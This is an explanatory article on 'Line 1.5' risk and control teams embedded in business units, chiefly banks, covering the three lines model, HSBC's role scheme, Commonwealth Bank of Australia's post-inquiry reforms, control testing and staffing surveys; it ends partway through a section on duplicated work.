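# "Line 1.5": risk and control staff placed inside business units, from banks to AI companies

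## What is a "Line 1.5" unit?

The three lines model divides up the work of managing risk inside an organisation. The people who run a business own its risks (the first line), a separate risk function oversees and questions them (the second line), and internal auditors check the work of both (the third line). Firms began to use the model in the early 2000s and adopted it widely after the 2008 financial crisis, according to *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a British industry body. Many people still use the older name, "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which codified the model in 2013, dropped the word "defence" in 2020, after critics objected that businesses succeed only by taking risks.

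A "Line 1.5" unit is a team of risk or control specialists that belongs to a business unit but does not itself run the risky activity. It is called "1.5" because it sits between the business (the first line) and the risk function (the second line). Many banks have such teams, and some AI companies similarly place safety staff inside the groups that build AI systems. It is an open question in either setting how far these specialists can restrain the colleagues they work for.

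### The three lines in a mortgage business

At a bank, for example, the head of mortgages decides what kinds of home loan to offer and to whom, and she is accountable for the ones that go bad. That makes her the risk owner, the manager who runs an activity and is accountable for its risks.

Her staff work with controls, which are steps meant to prevent or detect a failure. A clerk compares each applicant's payslips with tax records. A second underwriter has to sign any loan above, say, £750,000. Every evening someone reconciles the money that left the bank with the contracts that borrowers signed. All of these people are in the first line, and many banks also include the IT and operations staff who keep the lending system running. Balbir Bakhshi, Deutsche Bank's head of non-financial risk management at the time, told the trade publication Risk.net in *The three lines of defence* that a first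 line defined this way includes most of a bank's staff.

The second line is the risk function, under a chief risk officer, with compliance alongside it. Its staff set limits for the head of mortgages (perhaps no more than a tenth of new loans may exceed 90% of the value of the house), watch the figures, and challenge her decisions. To challenge a decision, in this sense, is to question it with enough knowledge and standing to change it. A junior analyst who emails a query about a spreadsheet and accepts whatever comes back is not doing that. Risk.net's article makes the same point about trading floors, where the risk function needs people experienced and senior enough to challenge senior traders, and does not always have them.

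Internal audit is the third line. Every year or so the auditors sample some loans, find out whether the income checks happened and whether the risk function noticed when they didn't, and report to the board.

Unlike the head of mortgages' own staff, the auditors have independence, meaning freedom from the influence of the people whose risks they judge. Independence has several parts (reporting line, appointment, pay and budget), and a person can have some without the others. Organisation charts show reporting lines in two ways. A solid line connects a person to the boss who directs, rates and pays them, and a dotted line connects them to a second boss who receives their reports but has less power. If an analyst has a solid line to the head of mortgages and a dotted line to the chief risk officer, the head of mortgages will decide her bonus and the chief risk officer will read her findings.

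Organization charts can also mislead at senior levels. FMSB warns about firms where business staff and the risk staff who oversee them report to the same regional head. It also reminds firms that a governance structure is not a reporting line. Sitting on a risk committee, for example, does not change who pays a member of staff.

### Specialists who own no risk

The mortgage business might also have a dozen people who work full-time on risk and control. They keep a register of what could go wrong, retest a sample of loan files each month, chase managers who have not yet fixed last quarter's faults, and gather the evidence that the risk function regularly requests. They are not risk owners, because they don't approve loans or answer for the losses. They are also not part of the independent risk function, because the head of mortgages hired their boss and sets their budget.

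The model in its simplest form has no obvious place for them. The closest thing to a definition is in *Anticipating change*, a write-up of a panel that IBM sponsored on Risk.net. It describes subgroups within the first line, sometimes called "1b", whose members do not necessarily own or directly control a risk but belong to a team with risk management as a primary responsibility. It defines "1a" as the control owner, meaning the supervisors or managers responsible for carrying out the steps that control the risk.

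Names for these units vary. "Line 1B" and "Line 1.5" usually refer to the same people, and FMSB uses both for what it calls a Control Office, though "1B" suggests a subdivision of the first line and "1.5" a team halfway out of it. The consultancy Oliver Wyman prefers "first line risk management", and in *Making banking's first line simple, nimble, and AI-powered* (2026) gives "control function" and "Line 1B" as the common alternatives. 1LOD, which runs events for first-line risk staff, addresses one invitation to chief control officers and to people from the "chief controls office", the "business control unit", "business risk management" and "business assurance". Other firms say "in-business risk".

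Units with the same name can do different jobs. Oliver Wyman attributes the differences to what each bank's regulators told it, how the bank is organised, how much work has moved over from the second line, and what its leaders' jobs have come to include. A chief control officer may cover a whole bank or only part of it. Anna Hardwick, who sat on the IBM panel, held the title for HSBC's global operations, for example. The panel used "1A" to mean control owners, but people also use it loosely for everyone in the business who is not in 1B.

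### HSBC's five roles

HSBC tried to avoid the problem by defining more specific roles. Jenny Birdi, its global head of operational risk audit, said in *Three lines of defence model still evolving, say practitioners* that the bank's first attempts at the model "caused a lot of confusion". Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, rather than from a borrower defaulting or a market moving. The bank then settled on five roles, which *The three lines of defence* lists. The last column below applies them to the mortgage example.

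| Role | What the holder does | Line | In the mortgage business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk owner | Manages a risk day to day | First | The head of mortgages |
| Control owner | Answers for the working of particular controls | First | The manager of the income-checking desk |
| Business risk and control manager | Helps the business assess its risks and controls | First | A member of the dozen-strong specialist team |
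| Risk steward | Oversees a type of risk from within the risk function | Second | A fraud-risk specialist under the chief risk officer |
| Operational risk officer | Sets the bank's overall policy and framework for operational risk | Second | The person who writes the rules for those assessments |

The business risk and control manager is the Line 1.5 post, although HSBC's scheme counts it simply as first line. HSBC still uses much of the scheme's vocabulary. Its page on *Reputational risk* names the group chief risk and compliance officer as the steward for that risk, and its advertisement for a *Risk and Control Manager* lists leading risk assessments and working with control owners among the duties.

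It is useful to distinguish the risk owner from the control owner. The head of mortgages may own the risk that applicants lie about who they are, while a manager in operations owns the identity check. If a fraudster gets through, both are accountable. The risk and control manager formally owns neither the risk nor the control, though they may have spent months testing the check.

### Four tests

These teams have so many different titles that a team's name is poor evidence of what kind of team it is. Four questions are more useful: who appoints and pays its head, whether it runs the activity, whether it can stop a decision, and whom it may tell outside the unit. Here are the usual answers for three teams that might work side by side in the mortgage business.

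| Test | Loan approval desk | Mortgage control unit | Risk officer seated with the mortgage team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints and pays its head? | Head of mortgages | Head of mortgages, sometimes with a say for the chief risk officer | Chief risk officer |
| Does it run the activity? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it stop a decision? | Yes, as part of lending | Only as far as the head of mortgages lets it | Often, where the bank's rules give the risk function that power |
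| Whom may it tell outside the unit? | Nobody in particular | The risk function, if it has a dotted line there | The chief risk officer, and through that office the board |
| Result | Line 1A | Line 1.5 | Second line |

The second question separates Line 1A from Line 1.5, and it puts some teams that look like risk specialists in 1A. For example, the underwriters who give the second signature on large loans belong in 1A even though they think about risk all day, because no large loan goes out without them, which makes them part of the lending process. Writing up the risk register is not part of that process, because lending would continue without the register.

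Line 1.5 differs from the second line in who appoints staff and sets their pay. The risk officer in the right-hand column may spend every working day among the underwriters, but she is still second line because the chief risk officer hired her and decides her bonus. She might be lenient with people she likes, which is a real concern, but a separate one from having a boss who would prefer her to be lenient.

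The other two questions are more useful for judging how independent a team is than for deciding which line it is in. The power to stop a decision is the least useful of the four for telling the lines apart. The version of the IIA's model in force until July 2026 described second-line work as expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, and did not mention a veto, so a risk team that can only object is still a second-line team. Escalation, which means taking a concern to someone with more authority, also doesn't follow the lines strictly in practice. FMSB points out that concerns can be raised through second-line or third-line channels even though the business owns the risk.

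Some units deliberately combine features of the business and the risk function. FMSB suggests a "mediated" pay process for 1.5 and 1B staff that reflects both their independence from the business's leaders and their responsibility to them. In the mortgage business, the chief risk officer could help set the control unit's bonuses, which would bring the unit closer to the risk function while keeping it in the business.

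### Place or activity?

Practitioners disagree about whether the mortgage control unit sits between the first and second lines or is part of the first, because they define a "line" differently.

Some definitions go by where staff sit in the organization. The Fair and Effective Markets Review, a 2015 British inquiry that FMSB quotes, placed front-line staff within business units in the first line and support functions such as risk management and compliance in the second. On this reading, the control unit is first line because it sits inside the mortgage business, which is first line, and "1.5" is a nickname.

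Others define the lines by activity. A senior operational risk manager at a UK bank complained in *The three lines of defence* of confusion on this point, and argued that a mature organisation should define the first line by risk-taking. HSBC's overhaul followed similar reasoning, assigning responsibilities by the process a person oversees, not the person's division. The IIA also took this view in its pre-2026 paper, which explained that the lines mark roles, not parts of a structure, and that one team, or even one individual, may hold first-line and second-line roles together. Jayant Kumar Dash (2025), a former executive director of the Reserve Bank of India, told an audience of compliance and risk officers that the change was a move from structure to role. For Britain's auditors, the Chartered IIA's *New lines* adds that talk of people who "cross" or "blur" a line has too often been an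 excuse for reinforcing silos. If this view is right, the control unit does first-line work when it helps a manager design a better income check and second-line work when it tests whether her staff use it, so it needs no "Line 1.5" label.

A definition based on activity covers nearly everyone. The IIA replaced its paper on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* page, and the risk commentator Norman Marks examined the limits of the new definition of the second line in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* (2026). Information security and finance partly fit the definition, and arguably production supervisors do too. Marks also recalls IIA leaders explaining in 2013 that they created the model to show how internal audit relates to management and other overseers, not as a framework for companies to adopt. That would help explain why the model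 leaves the place of specialists inside a business largely unclear.

The lines also depend partly on where staff sit in the organisation. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that under the new statement, second-line functions keep enough organisational separation to spot patterns and emerging risks. HSBC emphasises process but still seats its risk stewards in the risk function. This makes sense because even when two people run the same test on the same loan files, it matters if one of them depends for her bonus on the manager who approved the loans.

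A "Line 1.5" unit does second-line work but reports to a first-line boss. The term is meaningful only if both place and activity are considered, since place alone would put the unit in the first line and activity alone would put much of it in the second. The "half" is less helpful because it suggests a fixed distance from the business, when the distance varies between units. According to the IIA's earlier paper, even second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. A control unit is close to being second line if the chief risk officer helps choose its head and its staff may take a bad finding straight to the chief risk officer's office. A unit with the same name but neither of those protections is about as independent as the underwriters.

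## Why did banks create these units?

After the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors pressed bank managers to take charge of risks that many had left to the risk function. Someone inside each business then had to do the work, and part of Line 1.5 grew out of that. Banks may also have placed specialists in the business because they may do better work close to the decisions, or hired in a hurry to satisfy regulators. Once new rules made senior managers personally accountable for failures, they may have wanted staff who could show that they had done their duty.

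A bank can have all of these motives at once, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell them apart. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia is easier to study than most, because its regulator ordered an inquiry in 2017 and then required an outside reviewer to report every quarter on the bank's remedial work.

### Fines, and then paperwork

The crisis began with bad loans and securities, but banks also paid heavily for misconduct that came to light afterwards. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018), a panel's report to the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), describes a series of scandals around the world that ended in record fines and made bank boards familiar with the term "conduct risk". This is the risk that a firm's own people behave unethically or unlawfully, for example by selling customers products they don't need.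 Australian banks came through the crisis in good shape, the report notes, but had their own record of poor financial advice, dubious lending and mis-selling.

Misconduct is harder to manage from a distance than bad debt. A risk department can cap the share of risky mortgages and monitor the figures remotely, but it can't as easily see that a branch is selling credit card insurance to people who could never claim on it. The branch's own managers can, which is a large part of the argument for making business units responsible for their own risks. APRA made this point to Commonwealth Bank in December 2015, after a review of operational risk, when it required the bank to ensure that business managers clearly understood their responsibilities.

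Owning a risk involved a lot of administration. At Commonwealth Bank, a business had to assess its main risks and controls, test the important controls periodically, and do another assessment whenever it changed a product, system or supplier in a way that affected its risks. Staff had five days to log any incident or weakness they found. The bank's guide to these tasks was 119 pages long. According to one person interviewed by the inquiry, the central risk team wrote new policies and threw them "out there" for the businesses to apply. By early 2018 the bank's database held around 6,000 risks, 9,000 incidents and 3,000 issues (its word for weaknesses that had not necessarily caused a loss yet).

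A head of mortgages who did all of this herself would have little time left to run the mortgage business. She might also do it badly, because designing and testing controls takes specialist skills, which the bank's earlier reviews had found in short supply among its existing risk staff. The bank therefore needed specialists, partly because it had written rules so complicated that, as it admitted to the panel, businesses struggled to apply them. It had also begun to simplify the rules, which could reduce that need.

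Other banks also added control staff in these years. JPMorgan Chase, for example, did so after its "London Whale" trading loss of 2012. But a bank's total for control staff can include compliance officers and central risk staff as well as teams inside the businesses, so growth in the total is weak evidence that Line 1.5 grew.

### The risk function was doing the business's work

By 2017 Commonwealth Bank had been through a decade of scandals. It had mis-sold loans for buying investments, charged for financial advice that customers never received, and used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its insurance policies. Then AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, sued the bank. APRA announced its inquiry that August, and the panel reported in April 2018.

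The bank had tried several times over the years to make its three lines model, called "Three Lines of Accountability", work. Each business unit had its own version, with little documentation of how it worked in practice. Laker and colleagues found that business managers did not consistently take responsibility for their risks, and that the second line had been doing so for them. In the home loans business, second-line staff were reviewing files, verifying information and making credit decisions. Elsewhere, the second line had taken over the systems for managing country risk (the risk of losses from events in a particular foreign country), although two business units stood to benefit most from those systems. A bank-wide review in late 2017 and early 2018 found second-line staff doing first-line work in several other places.

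Earlier reviews had also found that the two lines duplicated each other's work and that skilled second-line staff spent their time on routine processing. The panel was worried that these problems had lasted so long.

Under this arrangement, a risk officer who has helped to approve a loan is badly placed to criticise the approval, and her work on loan files leaves her less time to check anyone else's work. In 2015, APRA reported that it saw no evidence of strong challenge from the bank's second line. By December 2017, the bank rated almost 12% of the key controls over its most serious risks as marginal or unsatisfactory, above its own warning level of 10%. The panel thought that gaps in second-line checking had contributed to this.

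The bank responded by handing the work back to Line 1. In the first half of 2017 it drew up principles for what each line should do and tried them out in home loans. In February 2018 it restructured the risk function of its retail bank, moving both tasks and people from Line 2 to Line 1. The risk team, which covered credit, operational and compliance risk, became much smaller, though the panel gave no headcount. The staff who stayed in Line 2 were to concentrate on review, challenge and advice.

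This is the clearest evidence for any of the explanations. At least some of the retail bank's "new" first-line risk staff were existing employees who now reported to a different boss. Such a move would increase the number of Line 1.5 staff even if the bank hired nobody. The bank had diagnosed the problem and begun its trial before APRA announced the inquiry, so the inquiry can't have been the original reason for the transfer, though APRA's 2015 demand may well have been part of it.

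### Who the chief risk officers answered to

Each business unit at Commonwealth Bank also had its own chief risk officer, who belonged to the second line. These officers had a solid reporting line to the group chief risk officer and a dotted line to the executive who ran the business. The bank wanted the dotted line so that the officers would stay close to the business, know its operations well and sit on its committees. The panel saw the benefit but worried about the conflict of interest. It did not ask the bank to abolish the dotted line, but recommended that the officers have enough independence to challenge the business effectively.

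The bank abolished the dotted reporting line anyway. Promontory, an IBM consultancy that independently reviewed the bank's remedial work, describes the new arrangement in its *Independent Review of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's Remedial Action Plan* (2019). The group chief risk officer became accountable for decisions on these officers' pay. The officers still sat in the business and had to attend its leadership meetings. In its April 2020 report, Promontory confirmed that the bank had rewritten their job descriptions and targets and corrected the staff directory, which had still shown the dotted line. Promontory also wanted the rules to make clear that the group chief risk officer would decide whether to ask business leaders for feedback on the officers.

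They ended up in the same position as the risk officer who sat with the mortgage team in the earlier example. As a side effect of the change, an executive who wanted her own senior risk specialist had to look for one in the first line.

### Chief controls officers

In August 2019 Commonwealth Bank (2019) announced that it had placed a chief controls officer in every business and support unit, to help leaders fulfil their accountability for risk and to drive the bank's remedial action plan. Promontory counted these officers among first-line roles.

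The second of those purposes suggests that the regulator's timetable mattered. On the day the inquiry's report came out, the bank formally undertook to give APRA the plan, which eventually grew to 177 milestones. The first deadlines were optimistic. When the panel reported, the bank aimed to finish dividing operational risk and compliance work between the lines by 30 June 2018, two months later. A year after the report, the plan's deadline for the same task was March 2020, and Promontory did not accept the task as complete until the last quarter of 2020.

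The bank also filled the new posts before it had settled what they were for. In April 2019, its plan had no milestone for defining the chief controls officers' role. The bank later added one, due in December 2019. It appointed a group chief controls officer to lead the others in the last quarter of that year. In April 2020, Promontory acknowledged that the officers now had a formal mandate, but it wanted more work on how they would deal with the second and third lines.

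Creating the posts before writing the job description is defensible, since people learn what a new job requires by doing it. Still, a bank that had started with a clear view of where it lacked expertise would probably have written the description first. Haste seems to explain the timing and the early confusion better than it explains why the posts exist, because the first-line work needed doing anyway.

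Protecting managers is the hardest motive to establish, though the incentive is clear. Laker and colleagues found that poor risk outcomes had carried "little sting" in the pay of the bank's senior managers, and wanted leaders' pay to depend on whether the problems were fixed. In July 2018 the Banking Executive Accountability Regime took effect for Australia's large banks, making senior executives individually accountable to APRA for their areas. Britain had introduced a similar regime in 2016. An executive who is personally accountable has good reason to want someone nearby who collects evidence that she took her duties seriously.

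Commonwealth Bank's description of the chief controls officers as helping leaders with "their risk accountabilities" fits this motive, as do its plans for an annual attestation by executive general managers, the layer of management below the top executives. But the bank's wording could describe either helping managers do their duty or helping them prove later that they did it, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The difference would show in the team's work, because a team that existed mainly for protection would put its effort into records and sign-offs, whether or not the controls improved.

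### What the officers did

Much of the chief controls officers' early work was project management. The bank delivered its plan to the business units in batches called "Drops", each containing new policies, training and risk assessments. The officers had to implement each batch in their own unit, work out how many staff it would need, and report progress to the non-financial risk committee that the bank had set up in every unit. They also shared information so that a unit with weak risk management could copy from a stronger one.

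By April 2020, Promontory described the chief controls officers as emerging as respected leaders across the bank. It said they raised concerns openly and challenged the central team that ran the plan. Their objections led to several changes in the eighth batch, while top executives were postponing parts of it, including assessments of conduct risk and data management, because the businesses could not absorb so much at once. The objections were probably sensible, but they were about how much risk work the centre was asking of the business. The business's leaders would have been glad to hear them, so they are not evidence that a chief controls officer would stand up to those leaders.

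The group chief controls officer wanted the other chief controls officers to spend less time identifying problems and more time fixing them. He also warned against overdoing the implementation. That is reasonable advice during a large repair programme, although it moves the job closer to line management. Promontory said it would keep checking that the officers showed "chronic unease", a term from safety-critical industries for never quite trusting that things are under control. The inquiry had found the opposite attitude at the bank, which it called "chronic ease".

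The plan ran into trouble that had little to do with its design. When the pandemic arrived in March 2020, the bank moved risk staff and senior managers to its pandemic response, and the plan's status went to red shortly afterwards. The retail, business and institutional banks and the technology and operations unit all had difficulty finishing their work on financial crime controls. Banking Day, an Australian trade publication, reported that staff were tiring of constant change and that units were applying the plan unevenly. Aussie Home Loans, a mortgage business the bank owned, was slow to adopt parts of the plan.

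Other difficulties came from the model itself. In January 2021 Promontory reported that several reviews of the three lines model had left the bank with a significant amount of "complex and challenging work", and warned it against finishing that work just to get it "over the line". In April 2021 Promontory found that the bank had dealt with several of the internal auditors' findings on the model but had more to do before the new division of work was established.

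The auditors had also just completed a separate review of the second line's checking, and the bank had several pieces of work to do in response. Three years earlier, the retail bank had moved staff to the first line so that the second could concentrate on checking and challenge. Giving up first-line work left the risk function with more time, but it still had to build the skills and methods for its own job.

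### Did the changes last?

Promontory closed the plan in September 2021, after concluding that the bank had carried out all the recommendations. A transition period followed until July 2022. The bank's group chief controls office and internal auditors then reviewed several times whether the changes were holding. This gave the controls office a lasting role after the plan it had helped deliver, but it also meant that a first-line office was helping to judge reforms of the first line.

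Promontory's *RAP Sustainability Review* (January 2026) finds that the bank had kept up its improvements in all 15 areas reviewed, including one covering the three lines model and second-line checking, and had continued to refine its practices. It also warns against complacency. The inquiry had blamed years of financial success for making the bank less attentive to risk, and by 2026 the bank was again performing strongly. Promontory thought that challenge could weaken in good times unless the board worked to maintain it.

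The bank commissioned this review from Promontory, which relied on information the bank supplied, meetings with its representatives over several weeks in late 2025, and observation of several of its risk committees. Promontory had also approved these reforms in 2021, so a harsh verdict would have reflected badly on its earlier work. None of this makes the conclusion wrong, and the review is fair evidence that the bank did not dismantle the reforms after the regulator's undertaking ended.

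It is weaker evidence that the new arrangements prevent misconduct. Promontory wrote that the test of the bank's response would be outcomes, above all for customers, but the published summary contains few facts about outcomes. The summary has no separate assessment of the chief controls officers and no figure to compare with the inquiry's figure for weak key controls.

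## What do these units do, and how large are they?

Commonwealth Bank's chief controls officers spent much of their time on a one-off repair programme. In an ordinary year, a control unit's work is more repetitive and consists mostly of checking and record-keeping. The mortgage business from earlier is again the example, now at the point where it pays out a loan.

### An ordinary year

The unit begins by mapping the process. A signed contract arrives, the payments desk records the bank details of the buyer's solicitor, a clerk checks them, and the desk releases the money. At each step, the unit asks the people who do the job what could go wrong. For example, a fraudster might email the desk posing as the solicitor and supply new bank details. The control is for a clerk to phone the solicitor's firm, on a number already on file, before paying into a new or changed account. The unit records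 the risk, the control and the manager responsible for the control. If that manager changes jobs and nobody updates the map, no one is responsible for the control.

About once a year the business uses the map for a risk and control self-assessment (RCSA). Managers rate how serious each risk would be without any controls, how well the controls work, and how much risk is left. The head of mortgages is supposed to make these judgements herself. But the control unit runs the meetings, brings the year's incidents and test results, and may well draft the ratings, so she can easily sign an assessment she has barely read. The risk function writes the method and questions ratings that look generous, and internal audit occasionally checks whether the ratings matched what happened later.

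RMA (2020), an American association for risk managers in finance, surveyed 135 institutions, and 44% said their second line did some first-line work. They repeatedly gave risk assessments and control testing as examples.

Between assessments, the unit tracks how close the business is to its risk limits. Suppose the head of mortgages has a 10% cap on the share of new lending that goes to loans for nearly the full value of a house. The unit might warn her when the share reaches 9%, while she still has time to slow down. If the warning goes only to her, the risk function may not hear about the problem until she is over the limit.

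The unit also reviews new products. For example, the usual income check can't be used on a mortgage for self-employed borrowers, who have no payslips, so the unit works out what could replace it and takes the proposal to the risk function. The review goes badly if the sales team has already announced a launch date. Internal audit normally stays out of the approval so it can judge the product later.

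Before a visit from bank examiners, the unit gathers evidence, checks that the business has kept its earlier promises, and prepares managers for questions. Those managers, such as the head of mortgages, still have to answer the questions themselves. The examiners will also want the risk function's view, so it is awkward if its staff first hear of a problem in the meeting.

Few units do all of this. The consultancy Protiviti, which sells advice to such teams, surveyed their leaders at large financial institutions in 2018. According to Protiviti's *Agile Risk Management*, 57% recorded and tracked risks, controls and known weaknesses, 43% tested the business's controls, and only 36% advised on important strategic decisions and acted as a go-between with the other lines. So a typical unit then kept records and helped design controls, but had little part in deciding what the business should do.

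### Three missing phone calls

Suppose the control unit picks 60 payments at random from the 2,000 that the desk sent to new or changed accounts last year. Three of the 60 files have no record of a phone call. All three payments reached the right solicitor, so no customer complained and nobody lost money. The table shows how the bank should deal with the problem and how each step can go wrong.

| Step | Head of mortgages (risk owner) | Control unit (Line 1.5) | Risk function (second line) | Internal audit | How the handover can fail |
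| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find it | Gives the unit access to files and staff | Tests 60 files and asks the clerks about the 3 failures | Sets minimum standards for testing | Not yet involved | The tester and the desk manager settle it between themselves |
| Log it | Accepts that the problem is hers | Records it, estimates its size and proposes a severity rating | Challenges the rating and asks whether other businesses have the same fault | Can read the record | The unit rates it "low", and the risk function reads only the "high" ones |
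| Plan a fix | Chooses and funds the fix, and sets a date | Checks that the fix deals with the cause | Objects to a weak plan or a distant date | Can read the plan | The fix depends on IT staff who never agreed to the date |
| Carry it out | Answers for delays | Chases progress and reports it | Escalates if the work is badly overdue | Can follow progress | The person in charge leaves and nobody takes over |
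| Retest | Supplies recent files | Tests a new sample | Reviews the evidence and may retest some files | Not yet involved | The unit tests too soon, or too few files |
| Close it | Confirms that she accepts the remaining risk | Recommends closure | Agrees, or sends it back | Later checks whether the fix lasted | People treat a finished project as a working control |

The unit first has to find out whether the clerks skipped the calls or made them and forgot to record them, because the two problems need different fixes. Suppose the clerks admit they skip the call when the solicitor's line is busy. The bank would record this as an issue, and would also log an incident if one of the payments had gone to a fraudster.

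Three failures in 60 is 5%, which suggests about 100 missed calls among the 2,000 payments. But 60 files is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or 20 to 280 missed calls. Logging the problem as "three files" would understate it. A single payment sent to a fraudster could cost the bank the full price of a house, so searching all 2,000 files is probably worthwhile.

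The quickest fix is for a supervisor to check the day's files every evening. 1LoD's *1st Line Risk & Control Deep Dive* (2025) reports that speakers at an April 2025 conference on first-line risk complained that banks add such checks too often. One said that firms patch a failed control with another manual check, which then stays for good. Another thought that preventing this build-up was part of a control officer's job. It would be better for the payment system to hold the money until the clerk enters the time of the call and the number. A clerk could still enter a false time, but could no longer forget to enter one.

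This fix takes longer, and someone outside the mortgage business has to build it. The *Testing and Monitoring Industry Survey 2025* (2025), which the American industry association ProSight ran with the consultancy PwC, lists common first-line difficulties, including ownership of problems, planning and tracking fixes, and retesting.

The size of the retest sample also matters. If the fix achieved nothing and clerks still missed 5% of calls, a sample of 60 files would show no misses about one time in twenty, and a sample of 25 would show none more than one time in four. Even 60 files are not enough to detect a smaller fault reliably, since a control that fails 2% of the time would pass about three times in ten. A unit under pressure to close old issues could therefore choose a small sample and honestly report that a fault is fixed when it isn't.

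Handovers can fail even when nobody is hiding anything. A risk manager writing in ABA Banking Journal (2024) described first-line and second-line teams that turned out to agree about a risk process, although neither had known what the other was doing. The writer was pleased at first, but then saw the lack of communication as a serious risk in itself.

### Where the units sit

In the simplest design, each business has its own unit, whose head reports to the head of that business or to its chief operating officer. The first units were set up this way. *How first-line risk and controls (FLRC) teams can evolve* (Campanile, 2019) traces the units from their start in the trading businesses of large global banks, soon after the financial crisis, to their spread into operations, consumer banking, insurers and payment companies. More than 80% of the respondents to Protiviti's survey had some version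 of this decentralised design. Staff in such a unit know their business well, but separate units may test the same control differently.

The alternative is a control office that several businesses share. Many large banks are appointing a chief control officer to run one and report to a senior operations or administrative executive, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Banks Adapting to Digital Transformation By Overhauling Risk Management* (2026), a summary of Oliver Wyman's research. In the mortgage example, the person who found the missing calls would no longer work for the head of mortgages, though she would still work for someone with a business to run. Campanile, who advises banks at EY, warns that a central office can become too administrative and too far from daily work. He uses "Line 1.5" only for that kind of office, as a criticism, while most people also use it for the embedded teams.

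At many banks, a central office owns the methods and tools, and teams in the businesses do some of the work. ProSight reports that most institutions aim for this arrangement first when they reorganise testing, then centralise further where they can. Of the 26 institutions in its survey, 73% had a central unit that tested at least some controls.

Other units specialise in one kind of risk. New control teams on trading floors have concentrated on conduct, who may trade what, and controlling a sale or trade from start to finish, according to *How to upgrade your first line of defence*, an IBM-sponsored webinar page. Marsh McLennan's *Driving tangible resilience improvements* recommends a senior lead for operational resilience (the ability to keep services running through a disruption) in each front-line area, who might report to that area's chief operating officer.

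In the RMA survey, 47% of institutions put information security in the first line and 44% in the second. Large banks often have security staff in both. Risk.net's 2025 survey of 39 major banks is headlined *In more than 90% of banks, second line tackles cyber risk*.

### How common are they?

The clearest figure comes from a 2024 survey by the consultancy Crowe UK, which received 31 responses, 87% of them from insurers and the rest from other financial firms. *Risk teams under pressure as efficiency grip tightens* (McCaughey, 2024) reports that 39% of respondents, or about 12 firms, had a separate first-line team for risk or compliance. Those firms tended to be less confident that they were taking the right amount of risk. A firm that is worried about its risks has more reason to create such a team, so this doesn't mean the teams were doing harm. Isaac Alfon of Crowe said that some companies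 regard the team as an interim step until ordinary managers can do the work themselves.

Risk.net has compared in-business risk teams at regional banks, and *Regionals built first-line defences pre-CrowdStrike* reports that their size and reporting lines vary. A sample of 12 insurers with such a team and 19 without is a poor guide to banks. Protiviti's survey is also a poor guide, because it went to people who already led these units.

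### Headcount and cost

Protiviti found in 2018 that, at institutions with more than $100 billion in assets, these units generally had more than 200 full-time staff, and some had several thousand. At some large institutions, the number had more than doubled every year since 2014. Four doublings turn 200 people into 3,200, which fits Protiviti's description of teams that grew from a couple of hundred to several thousand. These were the fastest-growing units, and the figures are now eight years old.

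Hiring in one line can also lead to hiring in the other. McKinsey's *Transforming risk efficiency and effectiveness* describes a "two for one" pattern at banks. Banks that added second-line risk managers had to hire first-line staff to carry out the new requirements, and adding first-line staff led to more second-line hiring to oversee them.

The larger recent surveys mostly cover second-line staff. In the *Global Bank Risk Management Survey* (2026), by EY and the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association, 49% of chief risk officers expected their second-line staff to grow within three years and 30% expected cuts. A year earlier the figures were 68% and 16%. The respondents came from 101 banks in 31 countries, according to RE+D Magazine's *EY–IIF* (2026). But a bank could cut its risk function by moving people into business units, as Commonwealth Bank did, so we can't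 infer much about Line 1.5 from these answers.

McKinsey's *The next frontier in risk efficiency* reports that several of the more than 30 large banks it surveyed in 2021 had shrunk their second-line operational risk teams by handing monitoring and testing to the first line. But McKinsey's later *Global risk productivity survey*, which covered more than 40 banks, found that second-line operational risk staff grew by roughly 10% a year between 2020 and 2023.

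First-line risk management can take up 1% to 2% of a large bank's operating expenses, Crowdfund Insider reports from Oliver Wyman's work. At a bank that spends $20 billion a year, that would be $200 million to $400 million. Second-line risk functions cost about 2.5% of operating expenses in McKinsey's 2021 survey. If both estimates are roughly right, Line 1.5 is a large expense, but usually smaller than the second-line risk function. The two consultancies probably defined the lines differently, so the comparison isn't very reliable.

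In ProSight's survey, average yearly spending on testing and monitoring alone ranged from $2.5 million at institutions with up to $50 billion in assets to $35 million at those with more than $1 trillion. These figures don't separate the lines of defense, and some of the averages are based on a handful of banks at most, because the survey's 26 institutions are spread over several size bands.

Oliver Wyman expects that first-line units could cut the cost of work such as risk assessments and control testing by 30% to 50% over five years, partly by redesigning it around AI agents. The firm sells this kind of reorganisation, so it has an incentive to give a high estimate. In ProSight's survey, dated September 2025, 73% of institutions used no automation in testing and only 8% used generative AI for it, so there is plenty of manual work left to automate.

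Better surveys would only partly solve the counting problem. ORX, an association that collects operational risk data from financial firms, offers its subscribers headcount comparisons for cyber risk in its *Cyber roles and responsibilities checklist*, but even detailed data depend on what each firm calls first-line work. Alfon told McCaughey that comparing firms' resources is an inaccurate way to judge their efficiency, because first-line roles differ so much. The mortgage business could truthfully report 12 risk and control staff, 40 if it included the underwriters who give second signatures, or none if the bank kept its specialists in a shared office. None of those totals would include the hours that the head of mortgages and her managers spend in RCSA meetings.

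## Do these units duplicate the work of other risk staff?

A bank's mortgage control unit tests the income checks, the risk function may test them again, and the auditors later sample the same loans. Critics of Line 1.5 units make four complaints: several teams test the same control, managers answer the same questions for each team, staff numbers grow without any fall in losses, and managers start to treat risk as the unit's job rather than theirs. A bank can fix one of these problems and still have the others. For example, it could end every repeated test and still have a head of mortgages who never thinks about fraud because her control unit does.

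### Several teams, one control

People who work in these units complain about overlap. At the April 2025 conference that 1LoD reported on, one participant said firms had let the first line become "a bit too bloated". Another said that some had created a second "2nd line" inside the business, especially where they had moved compliance work there without redesigning it. PwC's *Reimagining functional collaboration for a new tech enabled blueprint* also describes teams in different lines that have almost identical skills and work on the same processes and data with separate tools. PwC sells consulting on how to reorganise such teams, and neither source measures how common the problem is.

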